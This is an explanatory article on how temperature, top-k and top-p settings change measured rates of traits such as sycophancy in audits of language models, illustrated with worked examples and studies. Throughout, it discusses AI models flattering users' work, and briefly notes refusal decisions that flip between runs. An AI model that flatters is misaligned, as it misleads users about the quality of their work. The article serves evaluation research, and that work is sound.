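# Temperature and sampling settings in measurements of language-model character

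## Trait rates and the settings that control a model's word choice

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The rules and numbers that govern the picking are called decoding settings. Because the picking usually involves chance, the same model can answer a question frankly on one run and flatteringly on the next, and the settings affect how often each happens. They therefore matter to anyone who measures a model's character, meaning traits such as honesty, warmth or a readiness to flatter. In 2026, several developers of leading closed models removed customers' access to the sampling controls. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, can still set them freely.

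### From a written standard to a rate

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. When users ask for a critique of their work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board". In the Spec's example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The compliant reply is warm about the poem, but it also points out that the lines depart from the usual 5-7-5 syllables and suggests another sensory detail. The violating reply is about as warm but does neither. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also directs Claude models to avoid sycophancy, and it lists flattery among the things people often see as corrosive.

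An auditor can derive the statement "does not flatter the user's work" from either document. This is a character criterion, a testable statement of how a model should behave, derived from its developer's written specification. Before anyone can test it, somebody has to write down what counts as flattery in each case, because both haiku replies are friendly and differ only in that one omits a remark about syllables.

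*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures compliance with the whole Spec. The suite has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Each prompt is a short conversation with its own rubric, a sentence or two on what compliance means in that case. A second model, the judge, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the tested model's reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. For the published results, the team sampled 20 replies to each prompt, or nearly 12,000 per model, according to the instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* code.

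A trait rate is the share of a model's responses, over a stated set of prompts, that show a given trait or break a given character criterion. A trait rate that counts breaches is called a deviation rate. Suppose an auditor writes 50 prompts in which people show off their poems, business plans and code, collects 20 replies to each, and the judge marks 34 of the 1,000 replies as flattery. The deviation rate is 3.4%. A model passes the criterion if its deviation rate is no higher than the pass threshold, so this model would pass at a threshold of 5% but fail at 3%.

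The pass threshold is easy to confuse with the judge's cut-off, which determines whether a single reply counts as a breach. Cut-offs vary between audits, and Anthropic uses a different one in Bloom, a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour. Bloom's "elicitation rate" is the share of test conversations in which the judge scores the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. On a suite for delusional sycophancy, with 100 conversations repeated three times, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.88 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.02 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. With a cut-off of 5 or 9, both rates could have differed even if the models had behaved identically.

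Prompts matter at least as much as sampling settings. Guo and Wolfe found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, complied with OpenAI's Model Spec in 72% of cases, a deviation rate of 28%. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) reported a rate of 11.7% for the same model on OpenAI's Spec, despite using what looks like a harsher test. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday requests, whereas the other audit broke the Spec into 197 testable tenets, had an automated auditor press the model over many turns, and checked each flagged transcript against the Spec before counting it. The audits differ in their prompts, judges and definitions of a breach, so neither figure can be treated as GPT-4o's overall deviation rate. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking their absolute scores too seriously, because they do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur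 in real use.

A trait's measured rate also depends on decoding settings, which audits report less reliably than prompts and judges. Guo and Wolfe give no temperature for the model under test. The command for reproducing their results does not set one, so the run uses the defaults of the software and the programming interface.

### From raw scores to a word

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At each step, the network compresses all the text so far into one long list of numbers and compares it with a similar list stored for each token, which gives each token a raw score called a logit (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter, so adding 10 to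 every logit has no effect.

A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v, and T for the temperature,

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) ÷ Σ exp(z(u) / T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Temperature is just the number that divides the logits before this happens. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities come through unchanged.

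Suppose a model is replying to the haiku and has written "Your poem is", and that its vocabulary has only five tokens, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The logits below are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Next token | Logit | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 (T = 1) | Top-p, p = 0.9 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 4.0 | 100% | 73.6% | 50.2% | 34.9% | 66.8% | 55.6% |
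| vivid | 3.3 | 0 | 18.1% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 33.2% | 27.6% |
| uneven | 2.8 | 0 | 6.7% | 15.1% | 19.1% | 0 | 16.8% |
| perfect | 2.0 | 0 | 1.3% | 6.8% | 12.8% | 0 | 0 |
| genius | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, here "charming", so in principle the same prompt always gets the same reply. Software normally treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, but the top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

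Every other method in the table involves a random draw. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw by raising the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. "Charming" has a logit 2 points higher than "perfect", which makes it about 7 times as likely at T = 1, about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens or reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. At T = 0.5, "genius" is still drawn about once in 370 times.

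Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. With k = 2, only "charming" and "vivid" remain, so the one critical word, "uneven", is removed along with the two gushing ones. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "uneven" as well, because "charming" and "vivid" total only 75.1% and adding "uneven" brings the sum to 90.2%. Both methods remove tokens by likelihood, which has no fixed relation to whether a word is frank or flattering.

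The settings also interact. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, so temperature affects how many tokens top-p keeps. With p fixed at 0.9, the nucleus in the example holds two tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and four at T = 2, where "perfect" is included again. If an audit reports only one of these settings, readers have to guess the others.

Aboulalaâ argues against treating the greedy reply as the model's typical reply and sampling as noise around it. If the top token has a probability of 50% at each of ten steps, a draw at T = 1 follows the greedy path through all ten about once in a thousand tries. The greedy reply is also not guaranteed to be the most probable whole reply. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that a very likely continuation can follow a less likely first word, which greedy decoding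 would not choose.

### Where nucleus sampling came from

The inventors of sampling methods were trying to fix bad prose and were not thinking about character. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, failed in opposite ways depending on how they decoded it. They gave it the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which tracks several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full set of probabilities produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle.

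They attributed the repetition to a feedback loop in which the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. They attributed the gibberish to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together carry more probability than they should. By Aboulalaâ's rough calculation, if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply is almost certain to include at least one token from it, and everything after that token builds on it.

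Top-k sampling already cut off the tail, but Holtzman and colleagues objected to its fixed number of candidates, k. A small k discards most of the reasonable words when hundreds could come next, and a large k lets in unreasonable ones when only one or two words fit. Rescaling then raises the probability of those unreasonable words. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer candidates when the model is more confident, and in their tests the number ranged from one to about a thousand. They generated 5,000 passages with each method, and nucleus sampling came closest to human writing in predictability, one of several measures they checked. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur in that position.

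These studies measured how truncation affects coherence, diversity and resemblance to human text. None measured whether it makes a model more or less flattering. An auditor who adopts p = 0.9 because it is customary is therefore using a value tuned for a different purpose.

### When a setting is a confound

A confound is something that differs along with the thing being compared, so that its effect can be mistaken for that thing's effect. For example, an auditor might test the old version of a model with greedy decoding and find a deviation rate of 3%, then test the new version at T = 1 and find 6%. The new version may be more inclined to flatter, or the two may be equally inclined and the whole gap may be due to the sampling. The data cannot separate these explanations, and running more prompts in the same way will not help, because the two versions would still be tested at different temperatures.

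Now suppose the auditor tests both versions at T = 1. Temperature still affects both rates, perhaps strongly, but it cannot confound the comparison because it is the same for both versions. It is instead a condition of measurement, so the result applies only to these two versions at T = 1. At T = 0.3 the gap might shrink or change sign. People who say that temperature "confounds" character tests in general are usually conflating confounding with this limit on how widely a result holds. Matching the settings removes the confound, but only testing at other settings shows whether the result holds there too.

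Measuring precisely does not remove a confound from a comparison. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model that labels 95% of texts correctly can still badly bias a management study if its mistakes are related to the variables under study. The same applies to the judge in a character audit, which is also a model that labels texts. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts drawn from three developers' specifications. It mainly measures consistency within each developer, so using the developer's own model as judge suits its question. If those scores were used to rank developers against each other, the difference in judges would be a confound.

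Whether a setting is a confound depends on what the auditor means to compare. To compare two sets of trained weights, the auditor has to run both at the same temperature. If the comparison is between two products as customers receive them, each product's temperature is part of the product, and equalising the two would mean testing something that nobody uses. Leaving the setting blank for both models does not guarantee the same temperature, since two interfaces may have different defaults.

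Much of the disagreement over how to run a character audit starts here, and there are four main views on which settings to test:

- **One repeatable setting.** Auditors should test every model at the same fixed setting, usually greedy decoding, so that others can rerun the test and no difference in settings can pass for a difference in character.
- **The deployed defaults.** They should use the decoding settings that a product or programming interface applies when nobody changes them, because those settings produce the replies that most people read.
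- **The worst selectable setting.** They should look for the highest deviation rate at any setting open to a user, or to an operator (a business or developer that builds a product on someone else's model), and require the model to pass there.
- **A spread of settings.** They should measure the rate at several settings and report how it varies, since a single figure hides whether the trait holds steady.

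## How a decoding setting changes a trait rate

Whether a reply shows a trait can depend on a single token. For example, a model might answer the haiku about hotel-room McDonald's with "Your poem is charming" and have only two possible next tokens. The token "but" leads to the remark about the syllable count, while a full stop ends the reply without any criticism, which violates the criterion against flattery. If the model gives the full stop a probability of 5%, the deviation rate on this prompt at T = 1 is 5%.

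### One choice between two tokens

Temperature divides both logits by T, so it also divides the gap between them. That gap is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. The odds at temperature T are therefore the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T:

p(T) ÷ (1 − p(T)) = [p(1) ÷ (1 − p(1))]^(1/T),

where p is the probability of the token that shows the trait.

In the example, the odds of flattery are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which makes the odds 1 to 361 and the deviation rate about 0.28%. The rate is 1.5% at T = 0.7, 12.3% at T = 1.5, and 18.7% at T = 2. Greedy decoding always picks "but", so the rate is zero. The rate stays below 50% at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change which token is more likely.

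Nucleus sampling changes the rate more abruptly. With top-p at 0.95, "but" fills the nucleus by itself, so the full stop is excluded and the deviation rate is zero. If "but" held 94.9% instead, the nucleus would also include the full stop, and the rate would jump to 5.1%. Software normally applies temperature first, so the nucleus also depends on T. At T = 1.5, "but" holds only 87.7%, so the nucleus includes the full stop and the rate is 12.3%.

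Small rounding differences between machines can change which answers top-p keeps. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for a random whole number and computed the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ran on two machines that round numbers differently. At T = 0.7, with numbers from 1 to 30, both machines gave the most likely number a probability of about 58%. Adding top-p at 0.95 left 5 possible numbers on one machine and 11 on the other, and raised the most likely number's probability to 80% on the first but only 68% on the second. Greedy decoding is also sensitive to rounding when the top two tokens are nearly tied. The machines chose the same number in 117 of 125 greedy comparisons, and in the worst of the other eight their answers did not overlap at all.

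### Many tokens and many prompts

Most traits can be expressed in many different words, so a trait that appears in most replies at T = 1 can disappear under greedy decoding. Suppose that after "Your poem is" the model gives 10% probability to each of six gushing words, such as "perfect", "flawless" and "genius", and 40% to the measured word "promising". At T = 1, 60% of replies gush. Under greedy decoding none do, because it always selects "promising". At T = 0.5 the rate is 27%, because "promising" goes from 4 times as likely as each gushing word to 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature favors the most likely single token, even when the gushing words are more likely as a group. Top-k has a similar effect, since with k = 3 at T = 1 only "promising" and two of the gushing words remain, and the rate falls to 33%.

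An auditor usually reports one rate over many prompts, and changing the decoding setting can raise or lower that rate. For example, an audit might have 90 prompts with a deviation rate of 5% and 10 harder prompts with a rate of 70%, where a single two-way choice decides the outcome on each prompt.

| Deviation or trait rate | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
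| One prompt, 5% at T = 1 | 0% | 0.28% | 1.5% | 5% | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| One prompt, 70% at T = 1 | 100% | 84.5% | 77.0% | 70% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| Six gushing words against "promising" | 0% | 27.3% | 45.3% | 60% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| All 100 prompts together | 10% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 22.8% |

The total deviation rate falls from 10% under greedy decoding to 8.7% at T = 0.5 and then climbs. Greedy decoding produces deviations on all 10 hard prompts and on none of the 90 easy ones. Raising the temperature slightly allows some good answers on the hard prompts while few of the easy ones fail. At higher temperatures, deviations on the 90 easy prompts outweigh that improvement. In this audit, lowering the temperature therefore makes the model better behaved over only part of the range.

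Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always spreads out the probabilities for a single choice on a single input, by any reasonable measure of spread. But the average over many inputs need not spread out, and they warn that the overall share of each answer may move unexpectedly.

A short piece of calculus gives the direction for one choice among any number of tokens. Let P be the total probability of the tokens that show the trait. As 1/T increases, P changes at the rate

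P × (1 − P) × (average logit of the trait tokens − average logit of the other tokens),

where each average weights its tokens by their current probabilities. Cooling the model therefore raises the trait rate when the trait's own tokens are, on average, the more likely ones individually, whatever their combined share. The gushing words are a majority of 60%, but each is less likely than "promising", so cooling reduces them. The factor P × (1 − P) is also close to zero when P is near 0 or 1.

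### Replies longer than one token

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The exact deviation rate on a prompt is the sum of these products over every reply that breaks the criterion. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates such a sum without sampling. The program extends the most probable partial replies first and runs a fixed check on each finished one. As it runs, it narrows a guaranteed lower and upper bound on the probability that a reply passes. On tests for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. The bounds apply to sampling at T = 1, which uses the model's raw probabilities. They are not guaranteed at T = 0.7, and the odds formula cannot convert them, because temperature acts on each token and not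 on the reply as a whole.

Lowering the temperature can raise a trait rate when it is applied token by token, even if applying it to whole replies would lower the rate. Suppose a model opens its reply with "What" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time. After "What" it chooses evenly among four flattering sentences, so each has a probability of 15% as a complete reply. After "The" it always writes the same critical sentence about the syllable count, which therefore has a probability of 40%. At T = 1 the model flatters in 60% of replies. If temperature acted on whole replies, T = 0.5 would square the five probabilities and rescale them, and flattery would fall to 36%. Real software applies temperature to each token, so "What" rises to 69%, the four sentences after it stay equally likely, and flattery also rises to 69%. Greedy decoding always opens with "What" and therefore always flatters,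 although the most probable complete reply is the critical one.

Several papers have studied this gap under different names. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes local annealing, which rescales each token's probability, from global annealing, which rescales the probability of the entire text. Local annealing takes little computation, but exact global annealing is infeasible because it requires summing the rescaled probabilities of every possible text. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the token-by-token version "myopic". Truncation has a similar problem. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares ordinary top-k and top-p with versions that discard the same texts but rescale whole texts instead of single tokens. For some models, the mathematical distance between the two grows in proportion to the maximum text length.

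Length also changes how strongly a trait rate responds to temperature. A long review of a business plan might have ten places where unearned praise could appear, each with an independent probability of 0.5% at T = 1. At that temperature, 4.9% of reviews would contain some. Applying the odds formula to that 4.9% gives 18.5% at T = 2, but the true figure is 49.6%, because the probability rises at all ten places. At T = 0.5 the formula gives 0.26%, while the true figure is about 0.03%. When one instance is enough to count, the rate responds more strongly in longer replies, whether the temperature rises or falls.

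The tokens in a real reply are rarely independent, since each one changes the probabilities of those after it. Because of this, raising the temperature can make text less varied, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token model. In their model, the slightly likelier first token (51%) leads to a nearly even choice of second token, while the other leads to an almost certain one. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more common, and so the even choice comes up more often. With their numbers, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the texts slightly less varied. The effect is only about 2% of the total spread, and they leave open whether it matters in real language models.

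There is better evidence that temperature affects a real model's later probabilities through the text it produces. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had the untuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B continue pieces of web text at several temperatures. They tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. As the text grew, entropy stayed roughly flat at T = 1, fell at low temperatures and rose at a high temperature. They favour the explanation that unsurprising text lowers the entropy of the model's next predictions and surprising text raises it. A high temperature thus produces odd words directly, and those words raise the entropy of later predictions.

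For short answers, an auditor can get exact figures by redoing the calculation at every token. Ansari did this for 29 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p using one set of stored logits, without running the model again. For replies of ordinary length, there are far too many possible texts to score, so the practical approach is to sample again at each setting.

### Conversations of many turns

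Trait rates also compound across replies. If a model flatters in 1% of its turns at T = 1, and the turns are independent, about 18% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99^20) contain at least one flattering reply. If a two-way choice decides each turn, the odds formula gives a per-turn rate of 0.01% at T = 0.5 and 9.1% at T = 2, which raises the share of 20-turn conversations with a flattering reply from 0.2% to 85%.

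Treating turns as independent is a strong assumption, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its later ones. If the model flattered in every turn of 1% of 20-turn conversations and never in the rest, the rate would be 1% both per turn and per conversation. If no conversation contained more than one flattering turn, a per-turn rate of 1% would mean that 20% of conversations were affected. The same per-turn rate is therefore compatible with any per-conversation rate from 1% to 20%. Auditors have to state which rate they report, and they cannot work out one from the other without looking at complete conversations.

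### Rating scales and broken answers

Personality questionnaires usually ask the model to rate statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the average rating. Suppose that at T = 1 a model rates "I like to be around people" with a 5 in 70% of draws, a 4 in 25%, a 3 in 4%, a 2 in 0.8% and a 1 in 0.2%. The average is 5.0 with greedy decoding, 4.6 at T = 1, 4.2 at T = 2 and 3.6 at T = 5, and it approaches 3 as the five ratings become equally likely. An item that the model rates low rises towards 3 in the same way. Very high temperatures therefore make every model look moderate on every trait and shrink the differences between models.

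An average near 3 can also have causes other than temperature. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models without a persona put 60% of their answers on the midpoint of a six-item scale and never used the ratings 2 and 4. Their answers collapsed onto a few ratings at every temperature. Entropy distinguishes this collapse from evenly spread ratings, which also average 3. Five equally likely ratings would have an entropy of 2.32 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people's answers and 1.24 for the models'. An auditor should therefore keep the full distribution of ratings as well as the mean.

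If the interface provides token probabilities, sampling may be unnecessary. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) administered each item 30 times at T = 1. For the seven models that provided their probabilities, the average of the 30 ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact expected score calculated from them. When the whole answer is one token, the same probabilities also give the expected score at any other temperature.

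The shift towards 3 occurs only if the model keeps answering with a number, and at high temperatures it often does not. The vocabulary contains five ratings and tens of thousands of other tokens, and raising the temperature makes those other tokens more likely. Suppose the ratings together hold 99.9% of the probability and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The other tokens then make up about 2% of draws at T = 1.2, 25% at T = 1.5 and 86% at T = 2. Answers therefore go from nearly all usable to mostly unusable within a narrow range of temperatures.

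In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), the share of valid outputs for most models stayed flat up to T = 1.5 and collapsed at higher temperatures. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which collected ratings of emotions, found most models incoherent at T = 2. At T = 1.5 the open models produced readable text, but more than 70% of their responses were in the wrong format and had to be skipped. In a sweep of the open model Mistral, the usable ratings barely changed with temperature. Lowering the temperature doesn't guarantee usable answers either. In the *Probabilistic Calibration* tests, one small Llama model gave valid outputs only 8.5% of the time at T = 0.5. A lower temperature makes a model's most likely answer more common, even if that answer is badly formatted.

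Discarding unreadable answers is safe only if they would have resembled the rest, and there is good reason to doubt that. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments. About 7% of 84,088 responses contained no readable yes or no, and the failure rate differed between test conditions. It also ranged from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28% for Qwen3 30B. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) found a similar pattern in housing advice from recent models. GPT-5.6 Luna gave unusable answers 4.7% of the time when the request gave no hint of the user's identity and 2.4% when it contained a certain name. Neither study varied temperature to produce these gaps, but they show that the rate of formatting failures can depend on what is being tested, and a high temperature causes many more of these failures.

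Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 replies at T = 1.5, can read 700, and finds flattery in 35 of them. The reported deviation rate is 5%. The rate over all 1,000 is 3.5% if none of the 300 unreadable replies would have counted as flattery, and 33.5% if all of them would have. Both *AMEL* and the housing study ran this kind of worst-case check. The housing study lost only 3.1% of its answers, and its result held even in the worst case. With 70% of the answers missing, the range would be too wide to be useful.

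### Concentrated probabilities

Temperature can substantially change rates like the 5% and 70% in the worked examples, but it has much less effect when the model is nearly certain. A deviation with a probability of 0.01% at T = 1 rises to about 1% at T = 2. Despite this hundredfold increase, an audit of 1,000 replies would find only about ten cases on average at T = 2, and probably none at T = 1 or below. A deviation with a probability of 99.99% is just as hard to shift, and persists at nearly any usable temperature.

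Chat models are often in this position because of post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on example conversations and on judgments of which replies are better. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effect with a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model choosing evenly among four tokens every time would score 4. Across Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of a reply, the drop was as large as 12 to 1.2. The branching factor usually fell further as the reply went on.

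A further test used accuracy on science and mathematics questions to check whether the narrower models responded less to sampling settings. Moving from T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to T = 1 with no truncation lowered the untuned Llama-3-70B's score by 18.6% and the tuned version's by 3.3%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 31.5% untuned and 19.8% after tuning, so post-training does not make every model insensitive to these settings. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence about character, since a model can reach the same answer in a warmer or colder tone.

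Requests for random numbers are a cleaner test because a model that follows the instruction should give each number equal probability. Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, and all of them spread probability less evenly afterwards. In Google's gemma-3-4b, the share of misplaced probability rose from 13.5% to 96.6%, just below the maximum possible of 96.7%, and the tuned model answered 17 almost every time. The favoured number varied between tuned models. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, favoured 17 before tuning and 15 afterwards. Top-p at 0.95 typically added only 3.5 percentage points to the unevenness, so the concentration came mostly from the models rather than the sampler.

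Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same pattern with the digits 0 to 9. The untuned OLMo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, chose no digit more than 14% of the time, while its post-trained reasoning version chose the digit 3 in 69% of its answers. They tried to correct the bias in other models by varying temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time. Temperatures up to 2 made the answers more even, but at every setting the answers still failed a statistical test for evenness by a wide margin. At temperatures between 2.5 and 10, the answers failed the test and also began to lose the required format.

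How much each stage of post-training contributes depends on the model. Yang and colleagues measured story-writing in two OLMo-2 models. In the smaller one, training on example replies reduced the branching factor by 42%, and training on preferences between replies reduced it by 21%. In the larger one, preference training had the bigger effect, with a reduction of 26% compared with 15% for training on example replies. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning reduces entropy more in larger models. All the direct measurements of concentration come from open-weight models, many of them small or a few years old, because measuring it requires the full token probabilities. It is reasonable to guess that the results extend to the leading closed models, but this has not been measured directly.

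A model's next-token probabilities can also be concentrated on average but spread out at the few tokens that determine a trait. Even with a branching factor of 1.2, a 300-token reply could go about 10^24 different ways. Most of those replies may be paraphrases of each other, but a few uncertain choices, such as between "but" and a full stop, can decide whether the reply is frank. An audit that found low entropy overall would still have to examine those choices or count traits in complete replies.

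How concentrated a model's token probabilities are also depends on the test format. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token when the tuned Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own chat replies, against 1.74 nats when it read ordinary web text, or about 1.02 plausible tokens against 5.7. Their tuned models were more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, and Llama was more certain in its default assistant persona than as characters such as a pirate or a scientist. Some audits give the model a conversation that another model wrote, or assign it a role. In those audits, its probabilities are probably more spread out than in an ordinary chat, so temperature would have more effect.

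## The case for one repeatable setting

Auditors who test every model at one fixed setting usually choose greedy decoding, partly because it removes random variation from sampling. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of producing flattery at T = 1. An auditor who samples one reply per prompt will count between 4 and 16 flattering replies in 97% of runs. Sampling 20 replies per prompt narrows the usual range to between 8.7% and 11.3%, but requires 2,000 replies instead of 100. Under greedy decoding, one reply per prompt is enough, and anyone who doubts the count can rerun the test.

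Noise on this scale occurs in real tests. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 128 runs of Meta's Llama-3-8B at T = 1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The best run scored 18.3 percentage points above the worst, so comparing two models on one sampled run each would give weak evidence that one codes better than the other. The Swallow LLM project, which runs a leaderboard of language models, uses greedy decoding in its baseline tests because "probabilistic decoding leads to unstable results".

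Some personality research takes the same approach. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to four models at temperature 0. They observe that at this setting "consistent results can be obtained from an LLM by querying single items", but warn that the answers are likely to change with the wording of the prompt. They therefore varied the prompt, combining five sets of instructions, five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two orderings of the scale into 2,500 versions. Across these, GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Because the sampler's randomness was turned off, nearly all of that spread must come from the prompts.

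Other researchers need the randomness. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used models as stand-ins for human participants and set its lowest temperature at 0.1, because identical answers have no variance, which is needed to calculate an effect size. Varying the prompts, as Huang and colleagues did, can restore variance at temperature 0, but it measures how much the model's answers depend on wording, not how much they would differ between two users who typed the same thing.

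### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

In practice, temperature 0 is less repeatable than the argument assumes. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions, and it never produced identical text in all ten runs for any question. On navigation puzzles, it chose the same option every time for 99.6% of the questions, but its wording was identical every time for only 46%. Longer answers were less stable, so a free conversation is probably harder to repeat than a questionnaire.

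The cause is rounding combined with server load, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in September 2025. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every step, and small discrepancies of this kind reach the logits.

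The same prompt can produce slightly different logits depending on how many other people are using the service. A server saves time by processing requests together in batches, which are larger when it is busy, and the arithmetic routines split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Usually this has no visible effect, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different word. Many engineers had attributed these differences to the graphics chip, whose parallel parts might finish in an unpredictable order, but an American AI developer repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results.

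To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, it got 1,000 identical responses.

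An auditor may not care whether the text mentions Queens, but the split could also fall on a word that decides a trait. There is some evidence that this happens in models' behavior. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave four models harmful requests and recorded when the decision to refuse changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 23.6% at temperature 1 and still 5.1% at temperature 0.

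Anyone who runs an open-weight model can now make its output exactly repeatable, but the model runs more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Someone auditing a closed model has to rely on the provider to install such routines.

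SGLang's version also accepts a seed for each request, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. An auditor can repeat an audit at T = 1 and get every reply back word for word. This weakens the case for greedy decoding in particular, because a fixed setting at any temperature can now be repeatable. But a seed does not remove sampling noise. The auditor in the first example might count 15 flattering replies with one seed, and 15 again on every rerun with that seed, but only 6 with another.

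### The likeliest path and the usual reply

A more serious problem with greedy decoding than imperfect repetition is that the greedy reply may not match what users see or show the model's most common behaviour. A trait expressed in many different phrasings can be missing from that reply.

Song, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on a school arithmetic problem about karate lessons. The greedy answer was correct, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. An audit that used greedy decoding would record a pass on a question the model usually gets wrong at T = 1.

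One study compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 and no truncation, using seven models and several benchmarks. Greedy decoding scored higher on most of the benchmarks. The gap was largest in programming, where Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B changed places depending on the method. Qwen2-7B led by only 0.2 points under greedy decoding (23.7% to 23.5%) and trailed under sampling (16.1% to 18.4%).

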